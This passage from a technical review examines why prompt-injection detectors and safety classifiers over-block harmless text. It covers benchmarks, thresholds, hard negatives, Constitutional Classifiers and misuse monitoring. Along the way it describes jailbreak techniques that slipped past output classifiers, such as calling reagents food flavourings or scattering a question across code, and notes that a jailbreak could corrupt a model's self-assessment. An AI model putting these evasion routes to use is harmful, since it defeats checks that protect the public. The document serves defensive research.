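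Prompts with more trigger words may also differ in other ways, so *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) isolates the effect of the word by inserting a single trigger token into harmless text. This raised refusal rates by 40–50% in both guard models and language models fine-tuned to resist injections, while matched neutral tokens had no such effect.

A text's subject can also affect whether it is flagged. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two methods for training a language model to resist injections, StruQ and SecAlign, on 61 harmless texts with trigger words. StruQ's models refused 70–71% of them whatever the subject, including a note on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. SecAlign's models refused only 3.3–6.7% of general texts but 45–65% of texts about security, even though, according to the paper, their training had included harmless security documentation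 labelled safe to reduce such refusals. The sample is small, and these are models that refuse requests rather than separate classifiers, but the result is an early sign that adding harmless look-alikes to the training data doesn't always solve the problem.

### Adding new formats and harmless trigger words

Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard, later renamed PIGuard. It is the detector that gave a harmless JSON record about a password the maximum injection score. It is a DeBERTa model, and its final training set has 61,089 harmless examples and 15,666 attacks, nearly all from 20 public datasets. Li and Liu made two changes to this data.

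One change, meant to improve recall, added 435 attacks generated by GPT-4o-mini in 17 formats, including emails, JSON, HTML and log files, because the public datasets had few attacks in formats such as CSV files. It added no matching harmless examples.

Li and Liu made the other change to reduce false alarms. After training a detector, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so each one it flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of one to three flagged tokens. The sentences went through a further check for harmful content, and the published breakdown of the training data lists 762 of them. Li and Liu then retrained the detector from scratch.

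| Training data | NotInject prompts flagged | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With attacks in 17 formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With harmless trigger-word sentences | 10.6% | 15.3% | 71.6% |
| With both | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

The 435 attacks make up less than 3% of the attack examples, yet adding them raised the false-positive rate on NotInject by 11 points. They may also have contributed to the later failure on the password record. The detector had trained on 23 new attacks in JSON but on no similar harmless JSON, unless the public datasets included some.

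Retraining from scratch was important. When Li and Liu instead continued training the existing detector on the new sentences, it still flagged 31.9% of NotInject prompts. Using more of the new sentences reduced false flags on NotInject, but the detector also caught fewer attacks. With 500 sentences, it flagged 25.4% of NotInject prompts and caught 80.6% of attacks. With 2,000, it flagged 7.4% and caught 71.1%. They chose 1,000, which gave the best average over NotInject, other harmless prompts and attacks.

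NotInject influenced the design even though none of its prompts were in the training data. The added sentences also closely resemble NotInject, because the same model wrote both from the same instructions. A fairer test is the set of harmless look-alikes in PINT, a benchmark from Lakera. On that set, the added sentences lowered the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 8.9%, a cut of about a quarter, compared with nearly two-thirds on NotInject. Most of the gain therefore seems to depend on how similar the test prompts are to the added sentences.

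### Where NotInject stands now

Some current guard models make almost no errors on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard. On the prompts with three trigger words, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none, five others flagged between 0.9% and 3.5%, and Granite Guardian flagged 10.6%.

These models detect harmful content in general, and a question about ignoring a compiler warning falls well outside their definition of harm. In a 2024 comparison, Llama Guard 3 flagged only one of the 339 harmless prompts, but it also missed 72% of the attacks. Their low false-positive rates don't show that anyone has solved the problem for injection detectors.

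Hard negatives are harmless texts that resemble what a classifier is meant to detect, so they differ between classifiers. For general guard models, they include the prompts in PHTest, which sound unsafe but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of these prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard 20% and LLaDA-Guard 12%. The largest ShieldGemma flagged only 2%, but its F1 averaged 0.36 on six datasets of safe and unsafe text.

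LLaDA-Guard also differs from the others in how it reaches a decision. Instead of predicting the word "safe" or "unsafe", it hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them if it assumes one label or the other:

score = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the text better. Every hidden token contributes to the score, so a single alarming phrase should be less likely to determine the result. Lek and colleagues found that this method outperformed direct prediction with the same weights on five datasets, but they did not repeat the comparison on PHTest or NotInject. LLaDA-Guard's low false-positive rates could therefore also come from its training data or underlying model.

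In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a linear classifier on word frequencies in two collections of attacks. It flagged 65.2% of the harmless prompts in NotInject, but only 0.6% after they added NotInject examples to its training data. Its F1 on BIPIA fell from 0.770 to 0.730, while its AUC there stayed at about 0.90, so it still ranked attacks about as well as before. However, the added examples and the test prompts came from the same small collection, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would treat harmless look-alikes from other sources.

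### Security-related prompts from public sources

Shire and Kim built PIDS-Bench partly to answer that question. Its stress set contains 1,472 harmless prompts. They wrote 600 "curated" prompts to resemble attacks, with 75 in each of eight families, such as security education, guardrail design and harmless role-play. The other 872, the "external" prompts, come from three public collections of prompts and conversations: 664 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly. A filter selected these for subjects such as security, system prompts and instructions, whether or not any detector had flagged them.

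Attacks mislabelled as harmless could inflate the false-positive rate on such a set, so Shire and Kim audited 200 of the prompts. One annotator confirmed that 197 were harmless. Another, who didn't know the original labels or the detectors' outputs, agreed on 199 of the 200. Both annotators belonged to the project, but label errors on this scale would explain very little of the results below.

They trained three detectors on the benchmark's own training data and ran four released models without changing them. All the figures use a threshold of 0.5 or the model's own decision:

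| Detector | External prompts flagged | Curated prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 23.7% | 9.7% |

On held-out data from the usual sources, the DeBERTa detector had an F1 of 0.988 and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. Its false-positive rate on the external prompts was about 25 times as high. A product's overall false-positive rate would be about 16% if half of its harmless prompts were like the external ones, as might happen in an assistant for security staff, and 1.5% if one in a hundred were.

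Shire and Kim suggest that training specifically on injections causes the over-blocking, since the two more general models flagged less of the stress set than their own detectors did. The results on the external prompts don't fit this explanation well, because ProtectAI v2, an injection detector, flagged about a third as many of them as Llama Guard did.

The word-frequency detector is the easiest to interpret because it has one weight for each word or pair of words. Apart from very common words, the words that raised the injection score most included "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system". Of the external prompts, 39.2% referred to systems, tools or context, and 22.7% contained terms associated with overriding instructions. A request for help with writing a system prompt that resists role-hijacking scored 0.85. Nobody has shown that the DeBERTa detector relies on the same words, although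 its errors suggest something similar.

Even a crude keyword filter flagged harmless text that resembled an attack. Shire and Kim wrote a list of patterns that caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test and raised no false alarms there, but it flagged 22.9% of the stress set.

### The same prompts in JSON, and other subjects

Shire and Kim tested the effect of format by presenting 333 harmless prompts from the stress set in three new ways. The DeBERTa detector flagged 71.9% of them when they were values in a JSON record, 79.6% when other text surrounded them, and 91.8% when they followed a prefix resembling a system prompt. It had flagged 38.3% of the whole stress set in its original form. The prefix might change what some prompts mean, so the JSON result is easier to interpret.

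One-sided training data probably contributed to these false positives. About a tenth of the attacks in the benchmark's main dataset are instructions planted in tool calls or tool responses, while nearly all its harmless examples are ordinary instructions and questions for a chatbot. JSON would therefore be associated with attacks in the training data, as it would be for the company that added poisoned records without clean ones.

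A change of subject had much less consistent effects. Shire and Kim collected 250 harmless texts in each of four subjects from sources that they had used nowhere else, and had GPT-4o-mini write 250 attacks for each subject. These are the results for DistilBERT:

| Subject | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% |
| Law | 25.4% | 99.2% |
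| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% |

The false-positive rate for law varied widely between the five trained copies, but the word-frequency detector had almost the same rate, 25.2%. On code, however, the word-frequency detector caught 91.6% of the attacks that DistilBERT often missed. DeBERTa, the strongest of the three detectors, had an F1 of 0.960 over all four subjects, so its average drop was modest.

### Why a new threshold doesn't help

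Raising the threshold would remove few of the false alarms, because most of the harmless prompts that are flagged score well above it. In one copy of the DeBERTa detector, 32.1% of the stress prompts scored at least 0.9, 62.8% scored at most 0.1, and only about 5% fell in between. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would still leave a false-positive rate of about 32% on the stress set.

Shire and Kim tried the full range of thresholds for all five copies and kept the thresholds that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test. This requirement is fairly loose, since a detector with no false alarms could miss 9.5% of attacks and still meet it. Even so, the lowest false-positive rate on external prompts averaged 22.6% across the DeBERTa copies, and the best copy reached 15.0%. No copy of any of the three detectors got down to 10%.

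Temperature scaling, a common way of correcting overconfident probabilities, doesn't help either. It divides each logit z, the number that the logistic function σ turns into a score, by the same positive constant T:

s = σ(z / T)

Developers choose the temperature T on validation data, and for the DeBERTa detector it was about 2.02. A prompt that scored 0.99 has a logit of 4.6. Dividing this by 2.02 gives 2.3, which corresponds to a score of 0.91, still well above the 0.5 threshold. Dividing by T never changes a logit's sign, so no prompt crosses the threshold.

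The scaling more than halved the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities on the ordinary test, from 0.0114 to 0.0052, but the false-positive rate on the stress set stayed at 38.25%. Subtracting a constant from every logit instead would have the same effect as raising the threshold.

### What 419 hard negatives changed

Neither adjustment worked, so Shire and Kim changed the training data. They added 419 curated harmless prompts that contain security-related language and do not appear in the stress set, then retrained five copies of each of the two fine-tuned detectors.

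| Measure | DeBERTa, before | DeBERTa, after | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated prompts flagged | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| External prompts flagged | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| Whole stress set flagged | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |
| F1, ordinary test | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| F1, four specialised subjects | 0.960 | 0.947 | 0.889 | 0.862 |

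False alarms on curated prompts almost disappeared. On external prompts, DeBERTa's rate barely changed, and DistilBERT's seven-point drop could be due to chance variation between the five copies. Across the whole stress set, false alarms fell by about half, but this overstates how much the additions help in general, because nearly all of the improvement came from prompts that closely resembled them.

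Adding more of the same data didn't help within the range Shire and Kim tried. The rate on external prompts showed no trend in either detector with 100, 200, 300 or 419 added prompts. Even 419 prompts would be only about 1.5% of the enlarged training set, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect from a much larger pool.

A detector can fit the enlarged training set by learning to exempt prompts in the style of the curated ones. Like the format rule in the two-feature example, this doesn't require learning more about what an attack is. The experiment shows that the detectors learned something narrow, but it doesn't show exactly what they learned.

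### Is the cause missing coverage or the prompts' content?

It may be that the external prompts needed hard negatives from their own sources. Shire and Kim did not try this, but their results for the three collections offer some indirect evidence. The main dataset, which they split into training, validation and test parts, contained reworded harmless prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly and none from LMSYS:

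| Collection | Harmless prompts in the main dataset | External stress prompts | Flagged by DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 0 | 664 | 37.0% |
| OpenAssistant | 1,317 | 140 | 18.3% |
| Dolly | 576 | 68 | 4.7% |

The detector did best on the two collections that had contributed harmless training examples, as one would expect if coverage matters. But Dolly had a much lower false-positive rate than OpenAssistant despite supplying fewer than half as many prompts. Dolly's rate amounts to only about three false alarms in 68 stress prompts.

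The collections also differ in content. Shire and Kim marked external prompts that assign the model a persona, ask it to imagine a situation or tell it to run something. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the marked prompts and 24.7% of the rest. The difference persisted within a single collection, with rates of 62.7% and 38.3% among LMSYS prompts that matched the filter without discussing AI. Many attacks use the same constructions, and role-play alone accounts for 15% of the attacks in the main dataset.

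Constructions of this kind and the source of the text both seem to matter. The partial correlation with false alarms was 0.248 for the construction, with the source held fixed, and 0.169 for the source, with the construction held fixed. However, the marking covers only three kinds of phrase, so some of the apparent effect of the source could come from other differences in content.

DistilBERT had not trained on the sources of the medical texts, the financial texts or the external security prompts, yet it flagged at most 1% of the medical and financial texts, compared with 46.1% of the security prompts. An unfamiliar source is evidently not enough to cause a false alarm. The same results count against another possible explanation. GPT-4o-mini had reworded every harmless prompt taken from a public collection for the main dataset, so a detector may have learned to treat such wording as a sign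 of harmlessness. If this were the main cause, DistilBERT should have flagged many more of the medical and financial texts, which came from outside collections.

The most plausible explanation is that the detectors' training data lacked harmless examples that combined security language with the way people write to chatbots. Developers could test this by adding security-related LMSYS prompts to the training set and evaluating the detectors on others from the same collection, or by removing OpenAssistant and Dolly from training and checking whether false alarms on those collections increase. Shire and Kim leave both experiments for future work.

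Another task provides some support. The precision of Zhang and Ren's self-harm detector rose sharply after they trained it on harmless texts from language-model logs. The source need not match perfectly, since Dixon and colleagues added text from encyclopedia articles and still reduced the bias on template sentences, though only by 29%.

### Harmless examples that match particular attacks

Hard negatives can also help with harmless text unlike any in the training set. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes on the activations of six open models to detect injected tool outputs in AgentDojo's simulated tasks. In the standard training data for such probes, the harmless examples come from the same attacked tasks, before or after the injection arrives, so the label can be predicted without reading the text. A classifier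 that used only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98.

To remove these clues, Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example for attacks that use one standard format. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. They also added more moments from tasks without attacks, as well as the attackers' requests as plain text, labelled harmful, so that formatting wouldn't determine the label. The table gives medians across the six models for the same type of classifier, with a threshold of 0.5. "New applications" are parts of AgentDojo, such as travel booking, that supplied no training data.

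| Input | Familiar applications, standard data | Familiar applications, matched data | New applications, standard data | New applications, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins flagged | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Plain-text attacks caught | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

The harmless instructions are requests to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. Training on the matched data cut false alarms on these instructions by more than half, even though no probe had trained on them. The 419 prompts in PIDS-Bench failed to produce this kind of transfer. The matched data probably transfers because each clean twin or look-alike shares its setting with a particular attack, so a probe can't exempt the new examples just by recognising their style. However, Kale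 and Vishwanath wrote the harmless instructions themselves and inserted them into the same simulated environment. Real emails and documents would be a harder test, closer to the external prompts in PIDS-Bench.

Each kind of harmless example reduced false alarms most on text of its own kind. When Kale and Vishwanath added only clean twins, false alarms on twins in familiar applications fell from 57% to 22%, but the probes still flagged 89% of look-alikes. With only look-alikes added, the probes flagged 12% of look-alikes and 37% of twins. With both added, they flagged 9% of look-alikes and 16% of twins.

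At a threshold of 0.5, the matched data reduced false alarms but also lowered recall on plain-text attacks in new applications from 89% to 58%. Much of this loss seems to come from the threshold, because the probes' scores were lower overall in applications they hadn't trained on. When Kale and Vishwanath instead set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the matched data raised the share of successful attacks caught in new applications from 69% to 82%. However, most of these test cases were real attacks that had fooled the agent, not the plain-text attacks measured earlier, so the figures don't show that recall on plain-text attacks recovered fully.

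## How is a training set built to cover both sides of the boundary?

The 419 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim added to their training data all had much the same style, and their detectors learned to exempt few prompts outside it. Broader coverage requires a way to list the kinds of input on each side of the boundary and produce examples of each. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an unusually well-documented attempt to do this. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe writing a "constitution" of harmful and harmless categories, having a language model generate examples of both, and training classifiers on those examples.

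### Two written lists

The version with the most published detail detects only content about chemical weapons. Its harmful list covers making, obtaining and delivering Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly, as well as ways around export and purchasing controls. The harmless list has three groups:

| Group | Examples | Clue it makes unreliable |
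|---|---|---|
| Harmless chemistry | School experiments, cleaning products, very basic facts about chemical weapons | Chemical vocabulary |
| Harmful requests outside chemistry | Creating a bomb, hacking a power grid | Malicious intent in general |
| Harmless requests outside chemistry | Workout plans, purification of natural gas, scaling up agricultural production | Words such as "purification" and "production" |

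Sharma and colleagues don't explain each choice, but the groups match shortcuts that a classifier might otherwise learn. Some entries in the third group look odd unless you compare them with the harmful list. For example, "Developing release systems for a computer program" echoes an entry about release systems for a weapon.

Bomb-making counts as harmless here because this classifier covers only chemical weapons, and the model's own safety training has to handle other harms. A narrow definition like this can conflict with what a model has already learned. The team got the best classifiers by starting from a model that had only been pretrained. Starting from one that had also been trained to be helpful and harmless gave worse results, probably because that model had learned to treat more things as harmful, such as any discussion of explosives.

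### From categories to training examples

Sharma and colleagues generated the examples with a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. It wrote queries across the categories, then both harmful and harmless answers to each query. Another prompted model removed any refusals.

The paired answers are useful for training the output classifier, which checks the model's replies. If the same query appears with both a harmful answer and a harmless one, the classifier can't predict the label from the query's topic. Kale and Vishwanath's clean twins served the same purpose for injected tool outputs.

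The team then expanded the data by translating and paraphrasing examples, varying the system prompt, applying known jailbreak techniques, and combining these changes. In an earlier prototype, they augmented both harmful and harmless examples, which keeps the classifier from treating a translation or a jailbreak template as a sign of harm by itself. Detection improved with more training data and generally improved with more kinds of transformation.

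Codes and ciphers are an exception. The input classifier is trained to flag any attempt to set up coded communication, whatever the content, because an output classifier may be unable to interpret the coded reply. This policy deliberately flags even people with innocent reasons for using a cipher, whereas flagging harmless encoded text counted as an error in Akhi's experiment.

The training set also includes a fixed pool of ordinary harmless inputs and outputs. Anthropic collected this pool from contractors and did not use customers' conversations.

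### Choosing two thresholds

The input and output classifiers each need a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits on false positives. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On single-turn WildChat queries, the false-positive rate had to stay at or below 5%.

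With both classifiers in place, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The held-out attempts used techniques missing from the training augmentation, but they all targeted the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test is better evidence of how the classifiers handle new techniques than new subjects. The team also chose the thresholds using jailbreaks from the same collection, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high.

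### Why harmless examples help to catch attacks

To measure what the harmless list contributed, Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the text generated from it. They kept the fixed pool, so the training data still contained ordinary harmless text. Including the generated harmless text improved robustness by "over 40%", but they don't say whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If the weaker classifier caught half of the attacks, a gain of 40 points would bring it to 90%, and a relative gain of 40% to 70%. Either would be a large effect for data that contain no attacks.

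They attribute the gain to the threshold. An example with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the developers calibrate a classifier on 10,000 harmless conversations and allow it to flag 50 of them. About 9,900 are on unrelated subjects and score below 0.1. The other 100 are about chemistry, and the classifier, which has seen little harmless chemistry, gives them scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. To flag only 50, the threshold must be 0.75. If attacks have scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, recall is

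(1 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 42%

Now suppose that training on harmless chemistry moves the scores of those 100 conversations down to between 0.2 and 0.8. The threshold can drop to 0.5 with the same 50 false alarms, and recall becomes

(1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 83%

Recall has doubled even though no attack scores higher than before. The benefit would disappear if the new data lowered attack scores by the same amount, so the classifier must still be able to tell harmless chemistry from harmful.

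A shortcut may also have contributed. Without the harmless list, every harmful example was generated text, while the harmless examples came from a separately collected pool, so a classifier could partly fit the training set by recognising the source. It would then give high scores to harmless prompts that resembled the generated ones, and those scores would push the threshold up.

Another ablation suggests that subject matter also matters. The team removed one of the three harmless groups at a time, keeping the pool and the other two groups. Performance fell each time, most clearly for the output classifier, and no single group was the most important for both classifiers. Every version still contained generated harmless text, so the source alone couldn't predict the label. But removing a group also shrinks the training set, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the loss of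 particular subjects. Dixon and colleagues addressed this problem by adding the same number of random passages to a control model's training data.

The prototype's history is consistent with this. Its designers prioritized catching attacks, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team later used the improved method to train classifiers for the same hazards. These had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on that traffic and let fewer attacks through. The improvements included a much longer harmless list, but also more augmentation and new thresholds, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the list.

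### Attacks written by a model

The prototype's training data also included attacks from automated red teaming, in which one language model tries to jailbreak another. The attacking model outlines a multi-stage conversation, then writes the messages for each stage. If the target model's answer seems harmful, the attack is added to a pool of examples that the attacking model can imitate.

When Sharma and colleagues trained on every attack that had succeeded in this sense, the classifiers flagged too many harmless prompts. Many of the attacks had drifted from the original question, and including them lowered performance on the team's tests. To filter them out, the team asked a helpful-only model the original question directly, then kept only the attacks that had obtained much of the same information.

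Such off-topic attacks do damage because they put the wrong label on texts near the boundary. Suppose 30 of a hundred nearly identical harmless conversations are labelled "harmful". A score of 0.3 minimises the cross-entropy loss on them, so any threshold below that flags all hundred.

Even filtered attacks can unbalance the data, because they can teach the classifier to treat discussion of a dangerous subject as a sign of an attack. The team therefore added a nearly equal number of harmless conversations on the same subjects, with questions such as "What is sarin gas?" and "Are chemical weapons banned under international law?" The attacks and these conversations together generally made up less than 2% of the training samples. Sharma and colleagues call the balance critical, but note that not all of their practical advice rests on controlled experiments.

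The same method failed for the chemical-weapons classifiers. Preliminary experiments showed that some of the "benign" examples from automated red teaming were too close to the categories on the harmful list, which made the labels noisy, so the team left out all of the red-teaming data. Hard negatives are useful only if they are benign under the policy, which is harder to ensure for examples closer to the boundary.

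Attack generation has become much stronger. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the bug bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The automated system matched or beat the best human submission on all eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Developers can therefore obtain strong positive examples quickly, and correctly labeled harmless examples that closely resemble them may now be scarcer.

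### Which harmless questions the classifiers still blocked

The false-positive rate of the chemical-weapons classifiers depended heavily on who might be asking:

| Harmless input | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark | 1.50% |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26.05% |

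The figures for Claude.ai and WildChat count only refusals beyond the model's own. The Claude.ai rate of 0.38% is about 19 conversations. The team used a prompt to select WildChat conversations based only on whether they were about chemistry, so a few of the 34 blocked ones may have been blocked correctly. The GPQA rate is nearly 70 times the Claude.ai rate, and those blocks were probably mistakes because GPQA consists of exam questions.

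Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to the classifier's limited ability, since telling advanced chemistry from weapons chemistry takes expertise that a small model may lack. To support this, they report that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the chemistry questions when robustness was held constant. In a separate test of five model sizes, larger models also detected more jailbreaks.

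Coverage is another possible explanation. Most of the roughly 40 harmless chemistry categories concern school, household or industrial topics, such as fermentation, soap and batteries. Very few would prompt a generator to write doctoral-level questions. The effect of size doesn't rule this out, because a larger model may be better at extending what it learned from school chemistry. Adding a graduate-level category and retraining a classifier of the same size would test the two explanations against each other. In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false positives by adding categories that an earlier version had wrongly blocked.

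### Answers that make sense only beside the question

Some attacks got past the classifiers because of the text each one received. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe users who told the model to refer to dangerous reagents as food flavourings. The output classifier did not receive the user's message, so the answer appeared innocent. In other attacks, users scattered a harmful question among the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble the question.

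More examples of such answers would not have solved the first problem, because the same text can be harmless in reply to one message and harmful in reply to another. Injected instructions are hard to classify for the same reason when the classifier's input doesn't show whether the text came from a user or a tool. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. They found that their ordinary input classifier worked well in this role without special training.

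The exchange classifier took more compute to run, so the researchers developed a two-stage system in which a small classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, and a final version whose first stage is an activation probe. Human testers attacked each system. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

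| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system's lead over the two-stage system could easily be due to chance. At the two-stage system's rate, testers would have found fewer than two vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries.

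Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 system's 0.38%. Most of that difference doesn't come from the new architecture, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when they retrained it. A good part of the older design's drop probably comes from its new thresholds, which they set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, a much tighter limit than in 2025.

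Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the data didn't improve it. It caught jailbreaks almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. In the final system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores decided the outcome.

### Labels for unfinished answers

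A classifier that checks an answer while the model is writing it has to produce a score at every token, but its training label describes the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The ordinary cross-entropy loss over the shared paragraph is lowest at a score of 0.5, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet.

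Cunningham and colleagues handled this in the probe by changing how much each position counts in the loss. They first average the probe's logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, which gives a value z_t at position t. The weight of that position is then

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

where the sum covers all positions in the exchange and τ was 1. If the opening paragraph has logits of −4 and the dangerous instructions have logits of +3, a position in the opening counts about e⁻⁷, or 0.0009, times as much as one in the instructions. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. In an exchange that stays harmless, any position with a high logit gets most of the weight, so training concentrates on removing that false alarm. This suits the way the system works, since a single flag stops the rest of the answer. Jailbreaks succeeded most often when the team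 used neither the averaging nor the weights, and least often when it used both.

### Rewriting the lists after release

The average refusal rate can be 0.05% while the rate for some groups of users is far higher, as happened with the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When these safeguards flag a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, an older and less capable model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, almost all biology queries went to Opus 5 at launch. Users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

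Anthropic had accepted these false positives because its tests found that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution that separates permitted from restricted biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and textbook biology now get through much more often, while dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology remains restricted.

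The 85% reduction is in the number of fallbacks, which is different from the false-positive rate on a fixed set of harmless questions. Some of the reduction may come from a classifier that better separates two kinds of biology, and some from a deliberate concept shift, the decision to allow questions that the old rules restricted. The figure also doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new version catches.

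A training set generated from a written constitution is easier to change than a hand-labelled one, because developers can edit a category, regenerate the examples that depend on it and retrain. They still have to find out which categories are wrong or missing. User complaints reveal only the harmless questions that the system blocks, because people whose attacks succeed have no reason to report them.

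### Finding misuse that no list mentions

To look for the missing attacks, Anthropic began asking Claude to assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each response to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then reports whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the case, and gives a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

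On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority. Both percentages measure agreement with another model, so misuse that both overlook doesn't count as a miss. A conversation that only self-assessment flags counts as a false alarm, even if it is misuse that other methods fail to find.

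When misuse is rare, most alarms at this false-positive rate would be false even if the stronger classifier were always right, so the priority score matters a lot to reviewers.

Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and that it has helped them improve their other classifiers. It can find new kinds of misuse without training examples of each one, because a general question about safety can bring up harms that nobody has listed. A classifier trained on generated data learns the categories that people listed in advance. Developers can then add the new category to the constitution, along with harmless counterparts, and generate examples of both. A faster response to a newly discovered jailbreak is to retrain directly on variants of it. The method's weakness is that the user may have manipulated the same model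 that assesses the conversation, so a jailbreak that gets Claude to answer could also affect its assessment.

### What generated data cannot represent

A model can generate examples about both perfume and wastewater from a list of topics, but those examples don't show how often people ask about either. That information has to come from the calibration data, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues set thresholds partly on real conversations from WildChat. If a product's users ask about chemistry more often than WildChat's users do, the threshold will produce more false alarms than expected.

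Real inputs also carry much more context than a typical invented question. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average reply about 600. Inputs that long can include earlier turns, documents and code. The automated red-teaming pipeline can write long, multi-turn conversations, but those made up only a tiny part of the training data. A classifier can fail badly on lengths it was not trained on, as Kramár and colleagues' probes did.

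Language models wrote the examples and also did most of the checking, which included removing refusals and judging whether an attack had worked. If these models make the same mistake about which step in a synthesis is dangerous, the error can pass through every stage into both the training labels and the test results. People who red-team the finished system may discover it, but only if they know the subject well enough.

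The user's intent is the hardest thing for a training set to cover. Constantin gives two examples of medical research that involves dangerous material. Live vaccines require researchers to grow the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. A vaccine researcher and an attacker could send the same question about growing a virus. A generator can write that question under either label, but a classifier that receives only the text must give both copies the same score. More examples won't help it tell them apart, so the operator has to either choose whether to block or allow both, or obtain information about the user.

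For the gaps that data can fill, Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on text more representative of production traffic and generating examples that target places where the classifier draws the boundary wrongly. Production traffic contains ordinary requests that nobody would think to invent, but too few attacks for a classifier to learn much from. Generated examples can supply as many attacks and near-misses as the developers can label correctly.

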